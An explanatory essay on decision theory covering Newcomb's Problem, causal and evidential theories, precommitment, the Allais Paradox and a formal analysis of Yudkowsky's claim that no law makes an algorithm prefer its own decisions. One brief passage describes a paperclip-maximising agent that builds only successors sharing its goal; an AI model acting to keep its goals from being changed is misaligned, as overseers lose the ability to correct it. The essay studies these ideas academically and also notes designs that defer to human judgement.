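# Reflective consistency of decision algorithms, and why no law makes an algorithm prefer its own decisions

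## Decision algorithms and the choice between them

A decision algorithm is a procedure, mathematically a function, that takes a decision problem and returns one of the options in it. The problem consists of the options open to an agent, the states the world might be in, and the agent's beliefs and values. People follow such procedures all the time, mostly without writing them down. For example, a commuter might look out of the window each morning and take the bus if the sky is dark and her bicycle if it is clear. If she keeps getting soaked, she may consider going by the weather forecast instead. She is then choosing between algorithms rather than acts, and the one she picks will determine how she travels on many mornings.

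Her rule about clouds is too narrow to help her choose between the window and the forecast. An agent can apply a broader rule, such as "take the option with the highest expected payoff", to a problem she is facing, which yields a momentary decision, or to the question of which algorithm to run on future problems, which yields a choice between algorithms. An algorithm is reflectively consistent if an agent who uses it to choose between algorithms does not wish for a different one.

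Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) argued in *Timeless Decision Theory* that an algorithm can fail this test even though it also supplies the standard by which it is judged. He wrote that no law makes an algorithm prefer whichever algorithm agrees best with its own momentary decisions. The background to this remark is a long dispute in philosophy over what a rational person does when someone else has predicted her choice.

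### Newcomb's Problem and two decision theories

The physicist William Newcomb devised the central example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A superintelligent being, the Predictor, sets two boxes before a person, one open and one closed. She may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the Predictor forecast that she would one-box, and nothing if it forecast that she would two-box. The Predictor has since gone away, and nothing she does now can alter the contents. In Yudkowsky's telling, she has watched the Predictor play a thousand such games, some against one-boxers and some against two-boxers, and it was right every time.

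| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the Predictor did, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, as each column shows. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing. Yet the people who took only one box received $1,000,000, and those who took both received $1,000.

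Decision theorists have built two theories around this conflict. Both rank acts by expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes with each outcome weighted by its probability, and they differ only over which probability to use. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by the outcomes to be expected given the news that one has performed them. For an act A and possible states S, its formula is

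V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)

where u is the value of an outcome and P(S | A) is the probability of the state conditional on the act. Causal decision theory ranks acts by the outcomes they are expected to cause. One standard version has

U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A & S)

where A > S stands for the statement "if A were performed, S would obtain". Robert Stalnaker proposed this formula in a letter of 1972 and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked it out in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory*. Gibbard and Harper described V as a measure of how welcome the news of an act would be, and U as a measure of how well the act would serve the agent's goals.

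Suppose that the Predictor is right 90% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, and that value is measured in dollars. For the evidential theorist, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000. She therefore takes one box, and with these payoffs she would do so for any Predictor with an accuracy above 50.05%. The causal theorist reasons that her choice can't affect a prediction already made, so the probability p that the closed box is full is the same whether she takes one box or both. For her, one-boxing has an expected value of 1,000,000p, and two-boxing has an expected value of 1,000,000p + 1,000. She takes both boxes whatever the value of p, even if the Predictor is perfect.

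Causal decision theory has other formulations, because statements of the form "if A were performed, S would obtain" are sometimes neither true nor false. "If I were to flip this coin, it would land heads" may be an example. David Lewis replaced these statements with a list of hypotheses K, each a full account of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what she does. He evaluated an act A by summing P(K) × u(K & A) over the hypotheses. His formula gives the same answer as Stalnaker's in Newcomb's Problem.

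Causal theorists have their own counterexample, Solomon's Problem, in which evidential decision theory looks wrong. In Yudkowsky's version, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, while the gum itself gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of an abscess, compared with 99% of those who do not. Without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. Everyone is therefore better off chewing, but a decision to chew is evidence of having the gene, so the evidential formula counts against it. Some evidential theorists reply that an agent can notice her own craving for gum, after which chewing gives no further evidence about the gene. The drawback is that, according to the reply's proponents, the same reasoning leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's Problem.

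### Precommitment and dynamic consistency

Newcomb's Problem and the gum case differ when the agent can precommit, that is, irrevocably resolve in advance to act in a certain way. Yudkowsky imagines people who have acquired this power. Suppose that such a person hears of Newcomb's Problem the day before the Predictor examines her. If she resolves now to take only the closed box, her resolution is among the causes of the prediction, and the Predictor fills the box. The resolution therefore ranks higher under the causal formula, as it does under the evidential formula. In the gum case, a causal agent has no such reason to bind herself to abstain, because her resolution cannot affect her genes.

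Some causal theorists accept all this and still defend two-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that it may be rational for a person to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the Predictor looks at her, but that one-boxing is still irrational once the boxes are in place. On this view, a two-boxer chooses rationally even though she should have cultivated a disposition to one-box beforehand.

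An older use of precommitment is to guard against one's own later change of mind. Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer towards them, so before sailing past he has himself tied to the mast. This lets him hear the song without being able to act on the wish.

The economist Robert Strotz gave a general explanation of such cases in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, an essay on the history of the idea, credits him as the first theorist to trace the need for commitment to the way people discount delayed rewards. If a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each day of delay (exponential discounting), the ranking of two dated rewards never changes as the dates approach. Under any other pattern it can change. For example, someone who values a reward of size R, due in D days, at R/(1 + D) prefers 15 in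 ten days to 10 in nine days, since 15/11 is more than 10/10. Nine days later, though she has learned nothing new, she takes the 10, because it is now worth 10 to her and the 15, due the next day, is worth only 7.5.

An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes to act and she has learned nothing new, she chooses what she would have committed herself to earlier. Someone who plans a picnic and cancels it when it rains is not inconsistent, because the rain is new information. Inconsistency can involve risk as well as delay. Shefrin (2025) counts as dynamically inconsistent both the procrastinator, who keeps putting a task off until tomorrow, and the person who plans which risks to accept and then changes her mind when the time comes.

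The Allais Paradox, a pattern of choice that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, shows how inconsistent preferences about risk can cost money. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Many of the same people also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, even though the second choice is the same as a 34% chance of facing the first. Yudkowsky describes a game that exploits this. At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game continues only if the number is 34 or less. A switch then determines whether the player gets the certain $2,400 or the gamble on $2,500. Before noon she pays a penny to set the switch to the gamble. If the game continues, she pays another penny to set it back, so she has lost two cents and the switch is where it started.

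The philosopher Edward McClennen, whose work Yudkowsky draws on, distinguishes two ways an agent with such preferences can cope. A sophisticated chooser foresees her change of mind and accepts a loss to prevent it, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. A resolute chooser keeps to her plan and avoids that loss. Yudkowsky adds that it would be better still to decide by an algorithm that gives the same answer early and late, and so not need resolve.

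### Reflective consistency

Newcomb's Problem does not fit this picture neatly. A causal agent would bind herself to one box on Monday, but would take both if she faced the problem unprepared on Tuesday. She wants the same thing on both days, since she always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. Her choice differs because a resolution on Monday influences the Predictor, while a decision on Tuesday comes too late to do so. Causal theorists can therefore say with some justice that no preference has reversed. Yudkowsky answers that only outcomes should count, and that people who take one box receive the same million whether they decided early or on the spot. Two-boxers have little reason to grant him this, because the dispute is over whether a decision causes the million or merely accompanies it.

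In the third section of the paper, he generalises dynamic consistency to reflective consistency. He calls an algorithm reflectively inconsistent whenever an agent who uses it "wishes she possessed a different decision algorithm", even if her preferences never reverse. Let W(f, g) be the value that an agent who now uses algorithm f, and judges by it, expects from running algorithm g on the problems ahead. Then f is reflectively consistent on those problems if W(f, f) is at least W(f, g) for every algorithm g that she might have instead.

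Yudkowsky's treatment is less formal than this notation suggests. He writes that he has never seen a general framework for computing the expected utility of abstract decision algorithms, and that one can therefore demonstrate reflective inconsistency only on particular problems, where one can calculate the consequences of two algorithms directly. So an algorithm may be consistent on one set of problems and inconsistent on another.

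Every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because she wishes that her future algorithm would make a different decision. The converse is false. On Yudkowsky's account, a causal decision theorist who expects to face Newcomb's Problem is reflectively inconsistent whether or not she counts as dynamically inconsistent.

An agent can be reflectively inconsistent even if she cannot act on her wish for a different algorithm. Yudkowsky's first example is a machine that can rewrite its own source code, but he also mentions a human weighing philosophies of decision, and he counts wistful regret at not having another algorithm as sufficient. But the regret must be about the algorithm. *Reflective Decision Theory*, an entry by radical_negative_one on the LessWrong wiki, describes the inconsistency more loosely, as a divergence between the agent who acted and the same agent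 looking back on the act. A gambler who makes a good bet and loses might seem inconsistent by that description, but she is not by the 2010 definition, provided she would want to bet by the same algorithm again.

Yudkowsky wrote the paper for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its main aim is a new theory of choice, and it uses reflective consistency to that end. He was dissatisfied with both existing theories and wanted one that recommends taking a single box in Newcomb's Problem but also recommends chewing the gum. He also wanted it to allow cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where two isolated players each do better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. His theory extends the diagrams that causal theorists use. It treats the agent's decision as the output of a computation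 whose result may appear in more than one place, such as the Predictor's forecast and the agent's act. He argues that on a large class of problems, evidential and causal agents would choose to imitate an agent of this new sort if they could rewrite themselves.

### Ratifiability and reflective stability

Ratifiability is one of two related ideas that are easy to confuse with reflective consistency. It is a property of acts. Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who did most to develop evidential decision theory, called a decision ratifiable if the act it selects still has the highest expected utility under the probabilities the agent would have once she had finally made that decision. With the same Predictor, who is right 90% of the time, someone who has settled on one box believes that the closed box is full with probability 0.9. She expects $900,000 from taking one box and $901,000 from switching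 to both, so her decision is not ratifiable. Someone who has settled on both boxes believes that the closed box is full with probability 0.1. She expects $101,000 from taking both and $100,000 from switching to one, so her decision is ratifiable.

Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable option, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Yet a day earlier, the causal agent who takes both boxes would have preferred an algorithm that takes one. The preferences differ because the ratifiability test compares acts with the prediction held fixed, while the prediction can vary with the algorithm if the agent chooses between algorithms early enough.

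Some problems have no ratifiable act. In an example from Gibbard and Harper, a man knows that he has an appointment with Death at midnight, that Death is good at predicting where he will be, and that he can be in either Damascus or Aleppo. Deciding on either city gives him evidence that Death will look for him there and that he would be safer in the other. He has a ratifiable option only if he can let a coin decide and Death cannot predict how it will land.

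In the short reference entry *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if, given the chance to build a successor or modify its own code, it will build only successors that think similarly in that regard. He illustrates the difference between this and reflective consistency with the satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a certain threshold. If the threshold is 50, a satisficer that expects 60 from a successor of its own type will approve of it, and to that extent it is reflectively consistent. But it will also approve of a successor that always takes the best option, if it expects 90 from that one. Satisficing is therefore not reflectively stable, because a satisficer that approves of its own algorithm may still replace it.

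An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips differs from the satisficer on this point. A successor with a different goal would ordinarily make fewer paperclips, so the agent builds only successors that share its goal. The goal is reflectively stable even if the agent would switch to faster methods of calculation.

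## The claim that no law makes an algorithm prefer its own decisions

The claim that no law makes an algorithm prefer its own decisions comes from section 6 of *Timeless Decision Theory*, "Renormalization", where Yudkowsky explains how a mind can conclude that its own way of deciding is bad. The section opens with a variant of Newcomb's Problem from Gibbard and Harper, in which the person opens the closed box first and may then take or leave the thousand dollars in the other. Almost everyone who finds a million in the first box leaves the thousand. Gibbard and Harper thought leaving it was absurd, since by then the million is theirs whatever they do. Yudkowsky objects that Gibbard and Harper are judging the choice by theories they already hold, and that someone who accepts a new theory only if it leads to the same choices as her present one will never change theories.

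Yudkowsky argues that people already judge their own algorithms, even though they have only their own brains to do it with. They read in psychology books that they overestimate small probabilities, or that they persist with a failing project because of what they have already spent on it, and some resolve to stop. They have judged that a habit of thought serves their goals poorly. He sees no paradox in this, because a mind can think about its own mechanisms just as it can think about car engines.

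The Allais Paradox is his main illustration. He traces the paradoxical preferences to a bias that gives small probabilities too much weight. The bias affects a person when she compares the gambles, but not when she asks whether to adopt expected utility as a general rule, because that question does not require her to weigh a small probability. The bias therefore does not stop her from rejecting on reflection what she would do on impulse. On this account, a flawed algorithm can repair itself if enough of it is sound.

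Yudkowsky then contrasts a decision algorithm with a political candidate's press officers, who have to defend everything the candidate does. He writes that no law obliges an algorithm always to "prefer the algorithm that best agrees with its momentary decisions". Such a law would amount to a theorem that all algorithms are reflectively consistent. He does not claim that every algorithm will find fault with itself.

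### The two statements in symbols

Yudkowsky states both the law and the theorem only in words. Writing them in formal notation lets us check whether one amounts to the other.

Let D be a decision algorithm and P a problem, and let D(P) be the option D selects in P. Let C be a set of candidate algorithms, and let M(P, C) be the earlier problem of choosing which member of C to use on P. In the commuter's case, P is tomorrow's journey, C contains the rule about clouds and the rule about the forecast, and M(P, C) is tonight's choice between the two rules. The options in M(P, C) are algorithms, so D(M(P, C)) is a member of C.

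An algorithm A agrees with D on P if A(P) = D(P). D prefers A to B in M(P, C) if D's own way of ranking options puts A above B there. Someone who maximises expected utility prefers A to B if she expects more utility from letting A face P than from letting B face it.

The agreement requirement is then:

*For every D, P and C, and for any A and B in C: if A(P) = D(P) and B(P) ≠ D(P), then D prefers A to B in M(P, C).*

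Universal reflective consistency is:

*For every D and P, and every C that contains D: C has no member that D prefers to D in M(P, C).*

The second statement covers only sets that contain D, because an agent can't keep her algorithm if it isn't one of the candidates. Apart from this restriction, both statements have to cover every C, because an algorithm may change how it ranks two candidates when two others are added.

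### Whether the requirement amounts to consistency

Both statements are false, so they are equivalent in elementary logic, but that doesn't help in judging Yudkowsky's phrase. It is more useful to fix a single D, P and C and check whether D could satisfy one statement while violating the other.

Suppose that D is in C. D agrees perfectly with itself, so by the requirement, D cannot prefer any algorithm that decides differently. That leaves only algorithms that make the same decision as D. If equal decisions earn equal payoffs, and the agent cares only about payoffs, then she has no reason to prefer one of these either, so she is reflectively consistent. Yudkowsky notes that most problems in the literature work this way, because in a table with one row for each act, payoffs cannot depend on how the agent arrived at the act.

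The inference fails if someone pays people for their method. Suppose a list offers $10 first and $20 second. D takes the larger sum and another algorithm, L, takes whatever comes last, so both take the $20. But a sponsor who can inspect people's reasoning gives an extra $5 to anyone who took the $20 because it came last, so D earns $20 and L earns $25. An agent who uses D and wants money would rather have L, so she is reflectively inconsistent. Yet she has not violated the agreement requirement, which has no bearing on a choice between D and an algorithm that agrees with it. Yudkowsky's own example of payment by method, the Alphabetical Box, favours people who choose by alphabetical order.

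Adding a rule that D must break ties in its own favour would close this gap, but only by stipulating consistency in the cases where the requirement does not ensure it.

The reverse inference, from consistency to the requirement, has two gaps of its own. One is that an agent can be indifferent between algorithms. Suppose two envelopes hold $10 each, and D takes the left one and B the right one. An agent who uses D doesn't wish for B, so she is consistent. But she doesn't prefer D to B either, so she doesn't meet the requirement. A weaker requirement would avoid this problem by permitting indifference and forbidding her only to prefer an algorithm that disagrees with D to one that agrees with it.

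The requirement and consistency also differ when D is not in C. Suppose the sponsor, instead of paying a bonus, takes $15 from anyone who chose the $20 because it came last. The agent would be content to keep D, which earns her the full $20. If her only options are L, which now nets $5, and an algorithm that takes the $10, she prefers the second. Under the requirement, she must prefer L, because L makes the choice she would have made. The requirement is therefore stronger than consistency, and following it here would cost her $5.

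The same thing can happen without a sponsor when the agent has several problems ahead. The word "best" in Yudkowsky's sentence suggests that agreement comes in degrees, and the simplest measure is the number of decisions on which two algorithms match. Suppose a woman must send one of two assistants to make ten decisions for her. The first will match her own choice nine times, but the tenth decision will cost her $1,000. The second will match her six times and lose her $1 on each of the other four. If she goes by the number of matches, she must send the first assistant, though any sensible person would send the second and lose $4. If she instead weighted each decision by the money that depends on it, the second assistant would score higher, but in ordinary cases like this one, "agreement" would then just mean expected payoff.

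So the two statements are not equivalent in general. For a single problem, the weaker form of the requirement is equivalent to consistency if D is in C, equal decisions earn equal payoffs, and the agent cares only about payoffs. The argument above shows that the requirement implies consistency. For the converse, suppose the agent prefers no candidate to D. Any algorithm that agrees with D is worth as much to her as D, so she prefers no candidate to that algorithm either. In Newcomb's Problem, equal decisions earn equal payoffs if the Predictor responds only to what people decide and not to how they decide it. Yudkowsky's "amount to" is accurate enough for problems of this kind, which are the ones his argument is about.

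### What one counterexample settles

One counterexample is enough to refute a statement about every D, P and C. Yudkowsky's is the causal agent who expects to face Newcomb's Problem. She wishes for an algorithm that takes one box, so she is reflectively inconsistent. She also prefers an algorithm that disagrees with hers to one that agrees perfectly. Her case therefore refutes both statements, whether or not they are equivalent.

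Counterexamples are easy to find if any function counts as a decision algorithm. D(P) and D(M(P, C)) are values of one function for different inputs, and a function can assign any value to each input. A programmer could write a lookup table that selects tea over coffee but, when choosing between itself and a table that selects coffee, selects the other table. The causal agent is a more interesting case because she applies the same rule to both choices and because her theory, unlike the table, is one that many philosophers defend as a theory of rational choice.

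The failure is not limited to causal decision theory. Yudkowsky's essay *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an online summary of his theory, claims reflective consistency only for problems in which an agent's algorithm affects her payoff solely through the type of decision she makes. A commenter replied with a tournament of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. A person must submit a program to play against programs that run the timeless theory. Those programs can read her submission, and each assigns equal probability to meeting her program and meeting another program like itself.

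If she submits a causal program, which always defects here, the others expect 2.5 from cooperating, since they will get 5 half the time. They expect only 1 from defecting, because another timeless program would then defect as well. They cooperate, and her program earns 6, whereas a timeless program would have cooperated and earned 5. She should therefore submit the causal program even if she decides by the timeless theory. Yudkowsky replied that the case was interesting but lay outside his class of problems, because the other programs respond to how her program's decision depends on theirs. This is a fair defence of the limited claim, but it could not defend a law for all algorithms and all problems.

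The refutation shows that not every algorithm is consistent, which still allows some algorithms to endorse themselves on every problem. Such an algorithm is easy to build. An agent who values keeping her present algorithm more than any payoff she could be offered will never wish for a different one, and Yudkowsky calls her consistency trivial. The refutation also does not settle whether inconsistency is a fault.

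### Law, norm and design goal

A law of the kind Yudkowsky rejects would hold for every algorithm, whereas an algorithm can violate a norm and is defective if it does. Pettigrew (2023) proposes a norm for decision theories in *On choosing how to choose*. A decision theory is self-recommending if using it is permissible by its own standards, and self-undermining if using it is not. Pettigrew argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct.

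He uses his norm as a test to narrow the list of candidate theories, and he finds that many popular rivals of expected utility theory fail it. The test can eliminate theories only if the law is false, because if every theory had to recommend itself, every theory would pass. He also denies that passing the test is enough to make a theory correct, since a theory that permits every option permits its own use and is plainly not correct. *Choosing How to Choose*, by Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, reports the same kind of failure among theories that allow for attitudes to risk. For some expectations a person might have about future decisions, these theories recommend what to choose and also class that way of choosing as impermissible.

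Yudkowsky later defended a norm of this sort. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), he and Soares expect the correct theory to endorse its own use. They give causal decision theory some credit for identifying its own flaws, but regard a theory that advises people to abandon it as soon as possible as a weak candidate for the correct account of rational choice. This is consistent with the 2010 remark, because one can expect a good theory to recommend itself while accepting that nothing guarantees theories in general will.

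The closest thing to an argument for the law comes from the study of belief. *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (Christensen 2013) quotes an argument by the philosopher Adam Elga about inductive methods, which are rules for forming beliefs in response to experience. Suppose that methods M and N prescribe different states of belief for a person who sees lightning and then a rainbow, and that M requires anyone who sees lightning to switch to N. Then M gives that person incompatible instructions. Elga concludes that a method is incoherent if it ever recommends a competitor over itself.

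One could try the same argument on decisions, since the causal agent's algorithm recommends taking both boxes but also recommends, in advance, adopting an algorithm that takes one. Even if the argument carries over, it supports at most a norm, not a law, because it assumes that methods can recommend their own rejection and counts this as a defect in those that do. It also may not carry over, because switching to one-boxing before the Predictor looks changes what is in the box, whereas switching from M to N does not change whether a rainbow appears. A causal theorist can therefore deny that the two recommendations conflict.

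Elga's conclusion is disputed even for belief. He aimed his argument at conciliatory views, which tell a person to move towards the opinion of a trusted adviser who disagrees with her. If the adviser rejects the conciliatory view itself, the view tells her to lose confidence in it. Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, therefore concluded that such views are refuted, and that a partly conciliatory view survives because it recommends conciliation on many matters but not on disagreement itself. Christensen accepts that the argument is a serious difficulty but maintains that modesty about one's own reasoning is defensible without this exemption.

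An engineer may want a system to be reflectively consistent whether or not rationality demands it. In his essay, Yudkowsky calls reflective consistency a strong desideratum for artificial intelligence that can modify itself. Although no law makes an algorithm prefer its own decisions, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that the engineer can't rely on a machine with a bad algorithm to notice and replace it. A causal agent would change its algorithm, but only to do better on predictions that the change can still influence.

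Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the limit with a case of blackmail. A researcher has obtained a copy of an agent's original source code, and can release a virus that will cost the agent and himself at least $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if studying the code makes him confident that the agent would pay. The agent may modify itself before he decides. An agent that would use this opportunity to resolve never to pay does better, because the researcher could work that out from the original code and would leave it alone. But a causal agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect what he infers from a copy he already has, so it sees no benefit in the resolution and does not make it. They conclude that designers must themselves give a system a good standard for judging its options, because a system that starts with a bad standard will not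 by default converge on a good one.

In a comment on *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that some of a system's settings, such as its decision theory, would not correct themselves automatically. Designers could work out the right settings and build a reflectively consistent system that has them, or they could build a system that defers to human judgement. The deferring system might later replace its interim decision theory with the one that people would endorse on reflection. Christiano thought this second approach significantly more promising, and it does not require the system to approve of the algorithm it starts with.

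## How a choice of algorithm departs from a choice of act

A causal decision theorist learns on Monday that she will face Newcomb's Problem on Tuesday. The Predictor, who is right 90% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, will examine her on Monday night. Until then she can either keep her decision algorithm or rewrite it so that she takes one box.

If she keeps her algorithm, she will take both boxes on Tuesday and the Predictor will probably foresee this, so she expects $101,000. If she rewrites it to take only one box, she expects $900,000. The causal formula gives these figures because a rewrite on Monday would affect the prediction. An evidential theorist assigns the same figures to the acts of taking both boxes and taking one. She would therefore pay up to $799,000 for the rewrite.

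Suppose she keeps her algorithm anyway. On Tuesday, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the closed box holds. In the earlier notation, D(P) is taking both boxes, while D(M(P, C)) is an algorithm that takes one.

The rewrite must replace the old algorithm. If she only made a resolution on Monday and reconsidered it on Tuesday using the causal formula, she would take both boxes, and the Predictor would probably foresee that.

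### Newcomb's Soda

Evidential decision theory can fail in the opposite direction. In Yudkowsky's example, Newcomb's Soda, experimenters randomly give half the subjects the Chocolate Soda and the other half the Vanilla Soda. Each soda creates a desire for ice cream of its own flavour, but subjects can't detect this desire by introspection. Each subject then chooses between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. The experimenters pay $1,000,000 to everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda, and $1,000 to everyone who eats the vanilla ice cream. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda.

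An evidential agent who has drunk her soda and is choosing an ice cream values chocolate at 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla at 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000, so she takes the chocolate.

Now suppose that she can commit herself before the experimenters assign the sodas, and that her commitment will hold whichever one she drinks. The assignment is random, so her commitment is no evidence about which soda she will get. Committing to chocolate is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $500,000, and committing to vanilla is worth 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = $501,000. So she wants an algorithm that takes the vanilla, because it gains her $1,000 with either soda.

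The $900,000 figure depends on what she believes about herself. The two 90% figures fit an even division of the sodas only if she thinks she is equally likely to choose either flavour. As she becomes sure that she will choose chocolate, the probability that she drank the Chocolate Soda, given that choice, must fall towards the original 50%, and chocolate is then worth about $500,000. She will still choose it if she thinks that only the Vanilla Soda, acting without her noticing, could make her choose vanilla. Choosing vanilla would then show that she had not drunk the Chocolate Soda, so it would be worth only $1,000. But if she thinks that choosing vanilla would have nothing to do with the soda, vanilla is worth $501,000 and the gap between the early choice and the late one disappears.

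*Chocolate ice cream after all*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends choosing chocolate. A commenter objected that if the evidential algorithm selects chocolate, everyone who uses it will eat chocolate, including the half who drank the Vanilla Soda. Someone who knows that she uses this algorithm should ignore the figures for people who choose in other ways, and among users of her own algorithm the choice is not correlated with the soda. The essay replies that the figures must apply to people who reason as she does and know about the study, because assuming that evidential reasoners are an exception would change the problem.

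This answer saves the counterexample only by assuming that the soda influences even careful evidential reasoning. Philosophers have disputed similar assumptions for decades. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) describes attempts to make evidential and causal theory agree by appealing to ratifiability or to "tickles", inner signs such as the craving for gum. Critics argued that these attempts failed, and Khan extends a newer one by Simon Huttegger that models how an agent deliberates. An evidential agent who deliberates this way may not choose chocolate. The counterexample applies to an agent who uses the plain formula with probabilities that still link her choice to the soda.

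### The Allais switch

Allais preferences make the choice of algorithm differ from the choice of act, even without a predictor or a hidden influence on the agent. The game with the switch has a 34% chance of continuing after noon. Before noon, the player pays a penny to swap a certain $2,400 for a 33/34 chance of $2,500, with either prize available only if the game continues. If it does, the player pays another penny to swap back.

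She would behave this way if she weighed probabilities by a simple rule, counting a certain payoff in full but taking a tenth off the weight of any uncertain one. Before noon both settings are risky. The gamble is worth 0.9 × 0.33 × 2,500 = $742.50 to her and the other setting 0.9 × 0.34 × 2,400 = $734.40, so paying the first penny seems worthwhile. If the game continues, the $2,400 becomes certain and she counts it in full. The gamble is now worth only 0.9 × 33/34 × 2,500, or about $2,184, so she pays to avoid it.

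An agent who weighted each payoff by its plain probability would not change her mind. If she cared only about expected money, the gamble would be worth $825 before noon and about $2,426 after, while the other setting would be worth $816 before noon and $2,400 after. Each early figure is 34% of the later one, so the order stays the same. This would hold for any utilities she assigned to money, because the chance of reaching the second stage reduces both sides in the same proportion. The tenth that the Allais player takes off can change the order, because it applies to both settings before noon but to only one of them afterwards.

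Before noon, she can also ask which algorithm she would prefer for the rest of the day. If she keeps her own, she will end up with the $2,400 setting, worth $734.40 to her, and will have paid to move the switch twice. An algorithm that moves the switch once and leaves it there is worth $742.50 minus a penny, so by her own standard she would prefer that algorithm. After noon, she would prefer her own again, because it takes the certain $2,400.

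### What produces the gap

In both cases with a million dollars at stake, the agent can give up $1,000 to choose the option associated with the million. Let d be the probability of the million if she chooses that option, minus its probability if she chooses the other. The option is then worth 1,000,000 × d − 1,000 dollars more than the other, so she prefers it when d is above 0.001. Causal and evidential agents calculate d differently, and for each theory there is a problem in which d depends on when the agent chooses.

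| | d for a commitment made beforehand | d for an act on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Causal agent, Newcomb's Problem | 0.8 | 0 |
| Evidential agent, Newcomb's Problem | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Causal agent, Newcomb's Soda | 0 | 0 |
| Evidential agent, Newcomb's Soda | 0 | 0.8 |

In Newcomb's Problem, a causal agent would choose an algorithm that acts differently than the agent itself does, because choosing an algorithm can influence the prediction, while the act comes too late to influence it. An evidential agent is inconsistent in the same way in the soda case, because its act is evidence about the soda and its earlier commitment is not. The causal agent is consistent in the soda case, as the evidential agent is in Newcomb's Problem.

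More generally, suppose that payoffs depend only on which option an algorithm selects, not on how it does so. An evidential agent values an act a at Σ P(S | a) × u(a & S). She values the choice of an algorithm A at Σ P(S | A) × u(A(P) & S), where P(S | A) is the probability of a state S given that she has chosen A in advance. Choosing A has the same value as the act it selects, A(P), if P(S | A) equals P(S | A(P)) for every state. A causal agent replaces P(S | a) and P(S | A) with P(a > S) and P(A > S), and the same condition applies to those probabilities. The condition usually holds in ordinary life. For example, a commuter doesn't affect the weather by choosing whether to look out of the window or check the forecast, or by deciding to take the bus.

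The Allais player meets the condition because she thinks a given switch position gives her the same chance of $2,500 at the second stage whether she sets it early or late. Her choice of algorithm still differs from her choice of act because she does not rank options by expected utility. The way she weighs chances reverses her preference between the two settings once one of them offers certainty.

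Yudkowsky objects that the causal agent's choice changes with the time of decision even though the outcomes do not. Outcomes are time-invariant, in the sense his argument requires, if each decision leads to the same results whether the agent makes it early or late. The Allais game meets this condition. Newcomb's Problem also meets it if we compare people by what they decide, because one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000 whether they decided on Monday or on Tuesday.

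By the same comparison, the soda case does not meet it. People who committed beforehand average $501,000 if they chose vanilla and $500,000 if they chose chocolate. People who chose on the spot average $101,000 with vanilla and $900,000 with chocolate. The evidential agent's early and late valuations match these averages, so she can say that she changes her choice because the results differ.

One can answer her by holding the soda fixed. With either soda, choosing vanilla pays $1,000 more than choosing chocolate, whenever the choice is made. But holding the contents of the closed box fixed in Newcomb's Problem also favours taking two boxes at any time, which makes the causal agent's choice on Tuesday look right. Time-invariance can therefore count against both agents only if one holds the soda fixed and lets the prediction vary. Yudkowsky's theory does this because the Predictor's forecast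 depends on the result of the agent's decision algorithm and the soda does not. Someone who rejects that distinction has no reason to accept the charge against the causal agent.

### Whether the causal agent changes her preference

A causal theorist can reply that no preference has reversed in the first case, because a choice on Monday affects the prediction and a choice on Tuesday does not. *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, another LessWrong essay, argues that one should take both boxes if deciding in the moment but commit to one box if deciding beforehand, and that the question has no right answer until someone specifies when the decision is made.

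The evidential agent can defend herself in the same way. Even on Monday, she would rather learn that she will choose chocolate on the spot than vanilla. Her commitment to vanilla is a different event from choosing it on the spot, and it is evidence of different things.

But she can't always use this defence. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes that a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He argues that standard evidential theory violates this principle and standard causal theory does not. One of his cases, which Wolfgang Schwarz retells in *Why ain'cha rich?*, involves bets on baseball. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1.

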